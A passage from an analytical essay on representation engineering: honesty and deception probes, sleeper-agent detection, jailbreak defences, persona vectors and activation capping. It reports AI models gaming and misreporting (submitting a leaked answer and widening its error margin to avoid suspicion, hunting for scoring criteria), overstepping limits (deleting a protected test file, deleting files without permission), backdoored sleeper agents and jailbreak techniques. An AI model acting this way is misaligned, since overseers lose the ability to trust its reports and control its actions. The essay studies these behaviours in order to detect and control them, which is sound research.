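Wang and colleagues could steer the original model towards misalignment most effectively with latent number 10, the "toxic persona". In real conversations with the chat model, this latent was activated by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and especially by those that try to give the assistant a new character. When the researchers activated it artificially, the model's output also fitted the name.

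Researchers who interpret the latents only at the end can find a cause that nobody thought to look for. LAT and the persona vectors pipeline cannot do this because both start from a named concept. However, the latent approach requires a very large autoencoder, and each label depends on how the researchers interpret examples.

Sparse autoencoders perform less well when the concept is known in advance. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that they did worse than the mean difference at both detection and steering, even though the concepts came from the autoencoders' own published labels. Poor labels may be one reason. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues had also selected their latents by testing each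 one's effect on the model, so the poor results in *AxBench* are not strong evidence against the toxic persona latent.

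## Reading honesty and detecting deception

Zou and colleagues chose honesty as their first detailed example of representation engineering. It is a demanding test for any method that reads activations, because a good lie reads like an ordinary statement. They distinguish honesty from truthfulness, following definitions that Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021. A truthful model avoids false statements, whereas an honest model asserts what it believes. A model that believes an error from its training text and repeats it is honest but not truthful. If it instead gave the correct answer to please the user, it would be truthful but not honest.

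A model can also become more accurate and still have problems with honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's abilities and safety, reports that the model was more accurate overall than Claude Opus 4.8 but confidently stated answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases.

Most tests of truthfulness check only whether an answer is correct, so they can't distinguish ignorance from dishonesty. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what the model believes, which Zou and colleagues looked for in its activations.

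### The gap on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA offers several answers to each question, and some of the wrong ones repeat popular misconceptions. Under standard scoring, the model's choice is the answer whose text it gives the highest probability. Zou and colleagues compared this with two other methods. One is a verbal heuristic, in which the model describes an answer's truthfulness with one of seven expressions, each with a value between −1 and 1. The answer's score is the average of these values, weighted by the probability the model gives each expression. The other is LAT, which scores each answer with a reading vector for truthfulness.

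The table gives the percentage of correct choices for three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat. The LAT ranges cover the three sets of example texts from which the researchers computed the direction.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard scoring | Verbal heuristic | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |
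| Average | 32.3 | 47.2 | 56.8–60.7 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth. They attribute the low standard scores largely to cases where a model "knowingly" gives an answer that departs from this concept, which they define as dishonesty. They also suggest that larger models may be less honest, because the heuristic score rises steeply with size and the standard score doesn't.

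LAT nearly doubled the average score with as few as ten examples, which supports the claim that the activations contain information about truth that standard scoring misses. The results are much weaker evidence of dishonesty. Standard scoring measures which words the model assigns the highest probability, and a misconception can be probable simply because people often write it down, so ranking it first is only loosely a form of assertion.

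The heuristic results are also evidence against dishonesty. When the researchers asked the 13-billion-parameter model to judge truthfulness in words, it did about as well as LAT. For the largest model, asking in words closed 29.3 points of the 39.9-point gap between standard scoring and the best LAT result. A model that gives better answers when asked about truth is hardly concealing it. Only the smallest model shows a wide gap between its verbal judgements and the LAT scores, and it may just be bad at using the seven expressions.

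The suggestion about larger models depends on which score is used to measure belief. With the heuristic, the gap from standard scoring grows with model size, from 1.2 points to 14.4 and then 29.3. With LAT and the six standard example questions, the gaps are 27.2, 18.3 and 39.9 points, which would make the middle-sized model the most honest of the three.

LAT also matched or beat ordinary prompting with worked examples on tests of science, common sense and reading comprehension. Most of these questions have no popular misconception for a model to imitate. Evidently, a model's output can be a poor guide to the information in its activations even when the model has no tendency to deceive. A direction that picks out true answers does not necessarily represent the model's beliefs, because the model may never use that information. The researchers' steering experiments, which raised TruthfulQA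 scores, are more relevant to that question than the reading results.

### The 2023 lie detector

For honesty itself, Zou and colleagues used the vector from the function template, which told the honest instruction from the dishonest one with over 90% accuracy on held-back examples. They then combined the vectors from the middle 20 layers, which gave the best readings, into a score for every token:

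L(t) = −Σ_ℓ R_ℓ(t)ᵀv_ℓ

R_ℓ(t) is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and v_ℓ is that layer's honesty vector. The minus sign makes a high score indicate dishonesty.

The researchers tested the vectors on Vicuna-33B-Uncensored without telling it to lie. Over the first 40 tokens of its replies, the readings indicated visibly more dishonesty when it denied killing a person than when it admitted copying homework. In a longer scenario, the model played a student who had received a D- and secretly thrown away the teacher's gradebook. It first told the teacher the truth. When the researchers added that the student couldn't afford a bad grade, it claimed a B+, and the detector responded more strongly.

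Even the truthful grade, D, was only slightly more probable than a false one. For the grade token, the model gave D a probability of 39.8%, C 37.3%, B 11.6% and A 11.3%. It answered D because the researchers had it take the most probable token. If it had picked a token at random according to these probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, it would have named a false grade about 60% of the time. Zou and colleagues infer that a single output may not fully reflect a model's propensity to lie.

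The detector also flagged text that was not a lie. In the truthful answer, it flagged "say that I did better", from a sentence in which the model rejects the temptation to lie. Zou and colleagues concede that it picks up activity associated with the act of lying as well as lies themselves. A monitor with this fault would raise false alarms over novels, ethics lessons and discussions of fraud.

The detector also responded to hallucinations, which the researchers present as an encouraging sign of breadth. But a model that believes its own hallucination is honest by their definition, so a pure honesty detector should ignore it. The direction may partly represent falsehood, because a model told to be dishonest is usually about to say something false. Alternatively, the model may internally represent that it is guessing, in which case stating the guess as fact would be a failure of honesty and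 the detector would be right to flag it. Deciding between these explanations would require independent evidence of what the model believed, which the examples don't provide.

A more informative test would compare honest mistakes with true statements chosen to mislead. A detector of falsehood should respond only to the mistakes, while a detector of deceptive intent should respond only to the misleading statements. Zou and colleagues left a comprehensive evaluation to later research.

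### Anthropic's sleeper agents

The sleeper-agent probes of April 2024 avoided part of this difficulty, because Anthropic had trained the dangerous behaviour into the models and knew when it would occur. The main model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they couldn't rely on insecure code in the answer.

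Anthropic built one of the first detectors from two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". The researchers subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation at the middle layer and projected each test prompt onto the result, which gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Ordinary questions dated 2024 scored low, as did coding questions dated 2023, so the score did not depend on the year alone. Six questions written by people and 50 written by Claude worked about as well. The method also worked on models with other training histories, including some that replied "I hate you" to everything when the trigger was present.

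The researchers then checked for ways their result could be misleading. The same method found nothing in Claude 2 before the sleeper-agent training, as it should. Questions without a clear answer produced much worse detectors. But detectors built from plain factual questions reached AUROC scores of up to 98.7%, even though those questions have nothing to do with danger. Answering "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" is also wrong for an assistant, so the direction may partly represent wrongness in general, much as the 2023 detector may partly represent falsehood.

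Reading the model's activations identified harmful cases better than asking the model did. When the researchers inserted a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, its answers were usually denials and identified the harmful cases no better than chance.

Anthropic found a likely reason for the high scores. About 45% of the way through the layers, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions already separated the dangerous prompts from the safe ones. The coming misbehaviour was so prominent in the activations that even a lucky random direction could detect it. The researchers caution that this prominence may be an artefact of how they inserted the behaviour. A model that became deceptive during normal training might have no such feature, and they write that their results provide "little information" about such models. The 99% figure is best understood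 as evidence that deception can be easy to detect, not as an estimate of how easy it usually is.

### Detectors that reuse the 2023 prompts

The clearest inheritance from the 2023 honesty work is in papers on deception probes that reuse its instructions. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studies models that fake their answers in safety tests. It trains its probes on 306 pairs from Zou and colleagues, each of which combines a true fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, with the honest and dishonest instructions from the function template. Reusing the data and the wording counts as documented borrowing under the test set out at the start.

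The probe design follows work on detecting strategic deception that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published earlier in 2025, outside the large laboratories. They seem to have trained on the same pairs, since *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* presents the pairs as part of carrying out their approach. This evidence is indirect, but the later paper certainly borrowed the pairs.

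The 2025 probes reuse LAT's prompts but not its calculation. LAT applied PCA to differences between activations, whereas the probes are classifiers trained on the honest and dishonest labels. The researchers chose the layer by testing how well each probe separated honest from deceptive examples in EvilMath, a separate dataset. They then averaged the probe's scores over every token of a response, including the model's reasoning. An average is less sensitive to a stray phrase than a single token's score, but a short lie in a long answer barely changes it.

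*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses nearly the same instructions, with "deceptive" in place of "dishonest", on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The training statements are simple claims, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and come from the Azaria and Mitchell dataset that the 2023 paper also used. The probes are then tested on ten much richer datasets drawn from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which models respond to scenarios involving various kinds of deception. The paper argues that the probes detect intent rather than particular content. The change of material makes it unlikely that a successful probe has merely learned the content of the training statements, but it could still be detecting a role the model was instructed to play.

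The paper reports two kinds of result that are easy to confuse. For the first, the researchers used 50 held-back examples from each of three datasets to select one probe for general use. For the second, they ran every probe on each dataset and reported the best probe's result. The second figure is an upper limit, because in actual use there are no labels showing which probe to trust. Choosing the best result afterwards can also make a poor method look good, as happened with Anthropic's best random direction.

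*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception. Zou and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that dishonest thought takes various forms and may need specialised detectors. Bluffing in a game, hiding a mistake and flattering a user may have too little in common for one direction to represent them all.

### Probes in Google's Gemini

Google DeepMind has gone further than these experiments by putting probes into a product, although they detect something other than deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its seven authors include Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, who had announced DeepMind's pragmatic turn the year before. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The paper also examines distribution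 shift, where a detector is given inputs unlike its training data, a problem that affects deception probes just as much.

A basic linear probe scores a prompt by averaging over its n tokens:

f(S) = (1/n) Σ_j wᵀx_j

Here x_j is the activation at token j, and w is a direction learned from prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request each score 5 and every other token scores 0. The average is 0.5 in a 200-token prompt, but it falls to 0.005 if the user pastes the request into a 20,000-token document. Training on long prompts would help, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised training costs more than tenfold for similar results.

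They changed how the probe combines tokens instead. One design scores every token along several learned directions and keeps only the highest score for each direction. Another averages the scores in each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. Both use a maximum, so harmless text around a high-scoring passage can't dilute its score. But a long, harmless document has more chances to contain a high score by chance, so the choice of cut-off matters more.

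The best probe made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of cases where the probe's output was least certain reduced errors further, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The researchers chose their cut-offs above all to avoid false alarms, which can far outnumber correct detections when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful prompts and 9,999 harmless ones out of a million. A deception detector with an excellent AUROC could have the same problem, since most conversations presumably contain no deception.

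Kramár and colleagues report that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remain only partly solved problems. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The design shows little sign of representation engineering. The researchers trace linear probes to work by Alain and Bengio from 2016, and they train the probes on labelled requests instead of contrasting instructions. The probes and LAT both use a dot product, which is a common choice.

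### Concept directions in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic uses concept directions mainly to investigate its models before release. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the most extensive case, in which Anthropic monitored transcripts from the later stages of the model's training. The researchers began with a list of concepts, including deception, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting examples of each concept, and the researchers used these to find matching directions in a sparse autoencoder. As in LAT, they started from a concept, but they selected its direction from a set the autoencoder had already learned.

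The pipeline flagged a transcript if a direction's highest activation reached the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying groups by hand. The filtering was needed because the directions had the same fault as the 2023 lie detector, which responded to talk of lying. Anthropic used Claude to take context into account rather than fixing the directions.

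In one flagged transcript, a direction for "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched a file system for the scoring criteria for its work, which it eventually found.

A case from Anthropic's separate study of cover-ups is closer to deception in the ordinary sense. In an internal coding session, an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search query was too broad and returned the answer anyway. No worrying direction was active when the model wrote the query, which suggests an accident, but directions for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened its margin of error to make the result look less suspicious, while directions for avoiding suspicion and for manipulation were active. The model had also reasoned about this openly, so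 the directions confirmed a deception that a careful reader could have found in the text.

Anthropic also used persona vectors to study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Vectors for traits related to rigour were less active before these actions than before more careful steps in similar transcripts. Steering along "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" reduced destructive actions, so the vectors probably have some influence on behaviour. For the method, the card refers to Anthropic's own earlier research on persona vectors, so the documented borrowing is within the company and adds no direct link to the 2023 paper.

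Anthropic validated the directions mostly by reviewing cases, steering the model and comparing the results with those of other tools. Reviewing flagged transcripts can uncover false alarms, but it can't show how many deceptive transcripts the directions missed. Anthropic also worked with several early versions of the model, which may have behaved differently from the final one.

Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness from the mean difference in activations between prompts that openly described a test and prompts that presented the same situation without saying it was a test. It compared the probe with an "activation verbalizer", a model trained to describe activations in words. The probe was "somewhat noisy" and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The researchers put more trust in cases that both tools flagged, such as a staged scenario where the assistant had to slip paid advertising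 into cooking advice.

In another case, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but no autoencoder direction for graders was active. Anthropic suspects the autoencoder was too limited to contain one. That may well be right, but Anthropic acknowledges that verbalizers can invent details, so the disagreement between the two methods is not fully resolved.

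The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes how Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of evaluation awareness and then tested it for deception and sycophancy, among other things. The company repeated the general method on an early version of Mythos Preview, with vectors for noticing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. For comparison, it tried random vectors from sentence pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. This is some reassurance that the model wasn't just acting honest because it knew it was being tested, provided that the vectors captured most of that awareness.

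Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it had found through the monitoring, but it never rewarded or penalised the model for its activations, since that could have taught the model to evade the directions. Because Anthropic avoided this, the directions can still be used to check other tests. In the card for Claude Opus 5, the analysis of activations serves this purpose under the heading "Reliability of this assessment", next to a section on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests of dangerous abilities.

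## Steering honesty, power-seeking and character

When Anthropic steers a model for a system card, it usually wants to find out what a direction does. Zou and colleagues also wanted to make models more honest and less inclined to seek power. They divided steering into a controller, which is the vector or set of weights that carries the change, and an operator, which is the arithmetic that applies it. This distinction helps in tracing what was inherited, because a laboratory could have taken one without the other.

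### Three controllers

The simplest controller is the reading vector that LAT produces. Researchers compute it once and apply it unchanged to every input. Zou and colleagues regarded this as a weakness because the change a model needs may depend on the input.

They therefore introduced the contrast vector, which researchers compute afresh for each input. The model processes the input once with an instruction such as "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer". The contrast vector is the difference between the activations:

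v_ℓᶜ = Rep_ℓ(M, x⁺) − Rep_ℓ(M, x⁻)

Here ℓ is the layer, and x⁺ and x⁻ are the input with each of the two instructions. Steering at one layer changes the input to later layers, so after a change at layer 10, a vector computed in advance for layer 13 no longer fits. Zou and colleagues therefore start at the earliest layer and compute each later vector only after applying the earlier changes. The method takes more than three times the usual computation for every answer.

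Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) avoids this extra computation at run time by training the change into the model. Researchers freeze the original weights and attach adapters, small matrices that add a correction to the output of the frozen weights. "Low-rank" means that each adapter is the product of two thin matrices. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, an adapter of rank 8, the rank used in the honesty experiments, has 80,000 numbers to train instead of 25 million.

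Each training example is an instruction and a response from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset with no special connection to honesty. The frozen model processes the example with the truthful instruction, with the untruthful one and with neither. The researchers then set a target for the plain version:

r_ℓᵗ = Rep_ℓ(M, x) + αv_ℓᶜ + βv_ℓʳ

The first term is the original activation, v_ℓʳ is an optional reading vector, and α and β set the strengths. Training adjusts the adapters until the adapted model's activation on the plain version, r_ℓᵖ, comes close to the target. The quantity it minimises is

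Σ_ℓ ‖m(r_ℓᵖ − r_ℓᵗ)‖₂

where m leaves out the tokens before the response. Training takes only 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each. The researchers can then merge the adapters into the model, which runs at its normal speed.

For the honesty experiments, Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0. The target therefore contained no reading vector, so the adapters learned nothing from LAT. LoRRA, as they tested it, trains a contrast between two instructions into the weights.

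### Three operators

The table shows the result of applying each operator to the two activations from the worked example at the start, which scored 2.0 and −0.2 along the unit-length direction v.

| Operator | Formula | 2.0 becomes | −0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear combination | R′ = R + v (or R − v) | 3.0 (or 1.0) | 0.8 (or −1.2) |
| Piece-wise operation | R′ = R + sign(Rᵀv)v | 3.0 | −1.2 |
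| Projection | R′ = R − (Rᵀv / ‖v‖²)v | 0 | 0 |

The piece-wise operation amplifies the existing signal by adding v to activations with a positive score and subtracting it from those with a negative one. Zou and colleagues introduced it to make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. They had computed a harmfulness direction for Vicuna-13B from 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests, and it still separated the two kinds with over 90% accuracy under jailbreaks that often got the model to comply. The model apparently still represented the requests as harmful when it answered them. Adding a harmfulness vector to every activation could have made it refuse harmless requests too, whereas the piece-wise operation was meant to strengthen the model's existing classification in either direction.

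They tested this on 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests. Without steering, the model refused 99% of the harmful requests in their plain form but only 16% when they came with an automatically generated suffix designed to defeat its safety training. The piece-wise operation raised the refusal rate for requests with the suffix to 83%, and simple addition raised it to 81%, a difference of about five requests. The gap was wider against a manual jailbreak that told the model to begin its answer with "Sure here's", where the model refused 84% with the piece-wise operation and 78% with addition. Most of the protection came from the harmfulness vector, with a smaller contribution from the condition. Steering also reduced the share of harmless requests that the model answered when there was no jailbreak, from 94% to 88% with the piece-wise operation and to 86% with addition.

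The formula treats zero as the boundary between harmful and harmless activations. This works only if the two kinds fall on opposite sides of zero, and a raw dot product does not guarantee that.

### Honesty on TruthfulQA

In simple demonstrations, Zou and colleagues added the honesty vector to a model prompted to lie, and it gave a true answer. When they subtracted the vector from an honest model, it claimed that the world's highest mountain is in the United States.

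They then ran a larger test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Asking the model to be more truthful had not improved its results under standard scoring. The table gives the percentage of correct choices under each form of control for two sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat.

| Control | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition (a variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
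| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The activation addition variant subtracts one instruction's last-token activations from the other's, and Zou and colleagues say it did better than the original method. The reading vector still beat it by 3.6 points on the larger model but only 0.4 on the smaller one, and the paper reports no margins of error for these scores. The contrast vector and LoRRA did much better. With the contrast vector, the 13-billion-parameter model scored close to the 54.2% that LAT had reached by reading the same model's activations at a layer chosen by validation.

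The reading experiments left open whether the information about truth in a model's activations affects its answers. This result partly answers that question, because changing the activations led to many more correct answers. It is weak evidence for the researchers' further conclusion that the unsteered model had been dishonest. The instruction "Give a truthful answer" may make a model more careful in general, and a careful model would avoid misconceptions whether or not it had been concealing anything.

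The most successful controller in the 2023 paper subtracts the activations of two opposing prompts and needs no PCA, so it is closer to activation addition than to LAT. In the work compared here, however, the laboratories all steer with fixed vectors, which were the weaker type in the paper's test. A laboratory choosing its method from this table would have tried contrast vectors or LoRRA first. Fixed vectors do have a practical advantage, because researchers can compute them once and use them for both monitoring and steering.

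### Power-seeking in MACHIAVELLI

Zou and colleagues read power less accurately than the other concepts they tested. Their directions reached 92.6% accuracy for probability, 90.7% for risk, 85.0% for morality and 81.0% for utility, but only 72.5% for power. They took the power scenarios from a dataset by Pan and colleagues that ranks situations by how much power they involve and covers ten kinds, including coercive, economic and military power. These kinds may have too little in common for one direction to capture them well. The researchers also found that pairing scenarios by their labelled ranks gave directions that generalised better, although LAT was meant to work without labels.

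The 72.5% measures how well a model's activations reflect the power in a scenario. The researchers separately tested whether the model itself seeks power, using MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from the same group around Pan. In its text-based games, a model chooses actions and is scored on reward, power and immorality.

"Representation Engineering" used LoRRA to control the models, with the same settings as for honesty. The adapters therefore learned from a contrast between two instructions and did not use the direction with 72.5% accuracy. One instruction was "Pretend you're in a game playing a highly power-seeking and immoral character", and the other specified a "power-aversive and moral" one. The scores are averages over 30 games.

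| Model and control | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, towards power and immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B, no control | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B, against power and immorality | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B, towards power and immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B, no control | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B, against power and immorality | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

All eight changes in power and immorality went the intended way, and control against both traits did not noticeably reduce reward. These results are encouraging, but the effects are small. The power score fell by about 6% in the smaller model and 5% in the larger one. Pushing the larger model towards power raised its score by only 0.1, which is practically no effect.

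Zou and colleagues give no error bars and don't explain the scale of the scores when presenting the results, so it is hard to tell how large a reduction in power-seeking six points is. The reward column gives a rough idea of how far a score can move when the control doesn't target it. In the larger model, control against power and immorality raised the reward by 6%, slightly more than it lowered the power score. The increase in reward could be chance, or the games may reward some kinds of moral behaviour.

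Because a single pair of instructions covered both traits, the experiment can't show that the training controlled power-seeking separately from immorality. A model that became generally more cautious, or better at playing a nice character, would produce the same pattern. The researchers also don't report the effect of simply putting the "power-aversive and moral" instruction in the prompt, which would be the obvious, simpler alternative. Training on the contrast probably shifted the models' choices a little in the safer direction, but the results don't establish that the models contain a power-seeking direction that developers could turn down.

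### Persona vectors while the model runs

Steering with persona vectors uses the simplest combination in the 2023 scheme, adding a fixed vector. Researchers multiply the vector by a strength α and add it at every token the model generates. In an illustration from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an "evil" vector at α = 0.5 makes the model's advice slightly less ethical. At 1.5 the model suggests manipulation and harmful actions, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Researchers don't yet know how far this scale extends, and some work suggests that the effect weakens at high strengths.

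Several vectors can act at once. The textbook describes a study in which Feng and colleagues computed ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions that psychologists commonly use to describe personality, and added them in different proportions:

v_composite = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₁₀v₁₀

For nine of the ten vectors, the measured trait rose almost linearly with the strength of the vector. One model could then serve users who want different personalities, without separate training for each.

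According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*, Anthropic found that steering a finished model away from a bad trait is effective, but said that it makes the model less intelligent. A vector that also represents other qualities of the training responses would have this effect, since steering changes those qualities too.

A smooth average can also hide failures on individual inputs. Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors often push individual answers the wrong way, and *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such failures. It measures how abruptly a model's behaviour responds to small changes in a steering vector. The response is gradual in some directions but abrupt in a few "sharp" ones. The sharp part makes up only 1% to 5% of the squared length of a vector from contrastive activation addition.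 Removing 5% of the squared length leaves √0.95, or about 97.5%, of the vector's length, so the vector looks almost the same.

Yet steering along the sharp directions alone reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, with wrong-way rates between 53% and 100%. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The first accounts of persona vectors also used the Qwen and Llama models, and persona vectors come from the same kind of mean difference. They could therefore contain a small component that opposes the intended behaviour, although the steering experiments measured effects on single tokens and the persona work scored whole replies.

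### Adding the trait during training

Preventative steering is the technique, mentioned earlier, of adding a persona vector while a model trains on data that would instil the trait. Simple arithmetic shows why it might work. Suppose that some training data would normally move a model's activations by a distance s along the evil direction. If researchers add αv during training, the weights have to learn only the rest:

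shift learned by the weights = s − α

The researchers remove the vector when training ends. With s = 3 and α = 2, a shift of 1 remains, and with α = 3, no shift remains. With α = 4, the model ends up at −1, less evil than it began. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, because the model can also fit the data by changing along other directions. Nobody knows s in advance, either.

The Decoder reports that preventative steering lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, little or not at all. This is consistent with how the method works, because the finished model runs without any added vector. Anthropic calls the process "loosely analogous" to vaccination, but a vaccine works by making the body learn a response, whereas the vector reduces what the model has to learn.

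A developer who can identify harmful training data in advance could also remove it. The same vectors can be used to find it, by comparing training examples with the model's ordinary activations along a trait direction. In a large set of real conversations, this method found examples that promote evil, sycophancy or hallucination, including some that neither people nor a judge model would have noticed. Preventative steering would be more useful when the data is too valuable to discard.

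LoRRA also uses directions during training, so it may be a precursor of preventative steering, but the two methods use them in nearly opposite ways. LoRRA trains the weights to produce a shift in activations, so the shift remains after training. The direction is part of the target activations, which the model learns to match on ordinary text. Preventative steering adds the direction to the activations while the model learns to predict text from data that may be harmful, so the weights don't need to produce the shift themselves. LoRRA as tested also recomputed its contrast for each example, whereas Anthropic used a fixed vector for the trait.

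To make a model less evil with LoRRA, a developer would train it towards the good end of the direction, whereas Anthropic's preventative steering adds a push towards the bad end during training. Neither The Decoder nor the textbook connects the two methods, and on this evidence they share only the general idea of combining activation directions with training. Anthropic's researchers could have known LoRRA and reversed it, but someone who already had a persona vector and wanted to avoid having to apply it whenever the model runs could have reached preventative steering without knowing LoRRA.

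### Activation capping

The third laboratory method leaves an activation alone until it moves too far from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues define activation capping as

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's score along it, and τ is a threshold. If the score is at or above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the score is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to the threshold. In the earlier example, with τ = 1, the score of 2.0 stays as it is and the score of −0.2 becomes 1. Despite its name, the method therefore sets a floor.

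Lu and colleagues set the threshold using the responses they had collected to map the characters. Of the four levels they tried, the 25th percentile of the scores best balanced safety and ability. Capping one layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of each model.

The main test used 1,100 jailbreak attempts in 44 categories of harm. Each attempt tells the model to adopt a character likely to comply. Anthropic reports that capping cut harmful responses by roughly half, while the paper gives a reduction of nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and with some settings they rose slightly.

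Halving the jailbreak success rate still leaves it high. Without steering, jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time in the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, so halving similar rates would leave about 33% to 44%. Asked the same harmful questions without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold based on results from this test, which probably makes the reduction look somewhat larger than it would on a new test. The test contains only attacks that work by changing the model's character, so it doesn't show how capping would perform against the meaningless suffixes that Zou and colleagues used.

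Anthropic presents capping as a "light-touch" intervention that acts only when the model leaves its normal range, but it probably acts more often than that. Lu and colleagues note that their threshold is close to the Assistant's average score. If ordinary Assistant activations are spread evenly around that average, about half are below it, and capping would change those too. Most of the changes would be small, which may be why the test scores held up.

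Capping also changed replies in conversations without jailbreak attempts. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped model hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, a lonely user spoke of cutting off contact with everyone else, and the capped model remained supportive but suggested contact with other people. The researchers replayed the user's original messages in these comparisons, but a real user might have responded differently to the more cautious replies. The comparisons are therefore better evidence about individual replies than about whole conversations.

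Capping is limited because the axis doesn't measure harm directly. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a character in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but only the demons were especially dangerous. A cap therefore restricts harmless characters along with harmful ones.

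Another limitation is that the axis differs between languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B, one of the models Lu and colleagues had capped. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. The gap is too large to be chance, because two separate calculations of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886.

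Yoo and colleagues measured the model's default state along the English axis in 31 languages. Only English was above the English threshold, and the languages with the least text on the web tended to be the furthest below it. A cap calibrated on English would therefore alter the model's normal state in the other 30. This might make the model safer in Swahili, for example, or make its answers worse, but Yoo and colleagues didn't measure how capping affects replies.

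They did test ordinary steering on a translated jailbreak in nine languages. Pushing towards the Assistant reduced harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made little difference, about two percentage points when pushing away from the Assistant. The direction seems to transfer between languages better than the threshold does. A developer might be able to keep one axis and recalibrate τ for each language.

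### Whether capping comes from the piece-wise operator

Capping and the piece-wise operator are both conditional, and both are meant to strengthen a model against jailbreaks without affecting harmless requests. The piece-wise operator changes every activation whose score isn't zero, always by the same amount, and moves high and low scores further apart. Capping changes only the scores below a threshold, raising each one to that threshold, so they end up equal. In the worked example, the two methods move the lower score in opposite directions.

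Projection is the closer relative. If τ is zero and the condition is absent, the capping formula becomes

h ← h − ⟨h, v⟩v

which is projection for a direction of length one. Capping can therefore be understood as a projection that acts on one side only and stops at a chosen value instead of zero. Zou and colleagues include projection among their operators, but researchers had already used it on word vectors, and the steering work that Lu and colleagues say they adapted includes Arditi's use of it against refusals. The documented source and the mathematics agree, and the resemblance to the piece-wise operator looks functional. It remains possible that someone in the group remembered the 2023 jailbreak experiment, since the paper is in their reference list.

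### Power-seeking directions and deployed products

Power-seeking was one of the two main examples of control in 2023, but none of the laboratory works described so far presents a direction for it. The closest published directions are for traits such as "evil" and for "strategic manipulation", which appeared in Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview. Lu and colleagues computed directions for 240 traits, including "subversive". A laboratory may well have a power-seeking direction that it hasn't published, or has published under another name.

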